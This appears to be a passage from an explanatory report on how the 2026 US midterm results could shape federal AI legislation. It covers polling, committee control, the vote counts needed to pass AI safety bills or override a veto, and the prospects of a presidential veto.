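Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The poll also found that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

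### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). AI played a part, but Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) doubts that it decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures on data centres.

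Democrats will control the committees from January. Cantwell, who published her own framework in October, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her party will also be able to subpoena documents and testimony from AI companies, as Bracy explains in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026). Democrats are planning many AI bills for the new year, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

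Trahan already has less need to offer Republicans an override of state laws, because they will no longer decide which bills reach a vote. She now describes requirements like those in the July FRONTIER Act as "table stakes". Her revised bill would add evaluators inside the largest companies, reports on near misses, and a power to pause models.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills once the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and a committee will normally have to approve each bill before either chamber votes on it. The table uses Hashim's estimate, made the morning after the election while votes were still being counted, that Democrats might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. The table also assumes that all Democrats vote together.

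| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

If Democrats gained seven Senate seats, they would have 54 and would need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate, and 13 to override a veto. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but they could not use one to pass safety standards because Senate rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

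Winning four Republican votes looks possible, since Hawley has already sponsored several strong AI bills. Keeping Democrats united may be harder. Some want a ban on superintelligence and others would be satisfied with audits, so a bill strong enough for those who want a ban could lose the others' votes.

The largest uncertainty is whether the president would sign a bill. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that Trump keeps his veto. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, and thinks the midterm defeat could lead Trump to change his advisers and sign it. But two weeks after that forecast, Trump rejected "robust regulation", which is evidence against it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) also reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election.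 That loss gives Trump another reason to present himself as the industry's protector.

Congress has overridden only a little over a hundred vetoes since 1789. It overrode Trump once in his first term, in January 2021, on the annual defence bill. A president who vetoes that bill also delays military programmes and pay rises, so supporters of AI safety rules could try to attach them to it in a future year, as supporters of preemption tried to do with their proposal in 2025.
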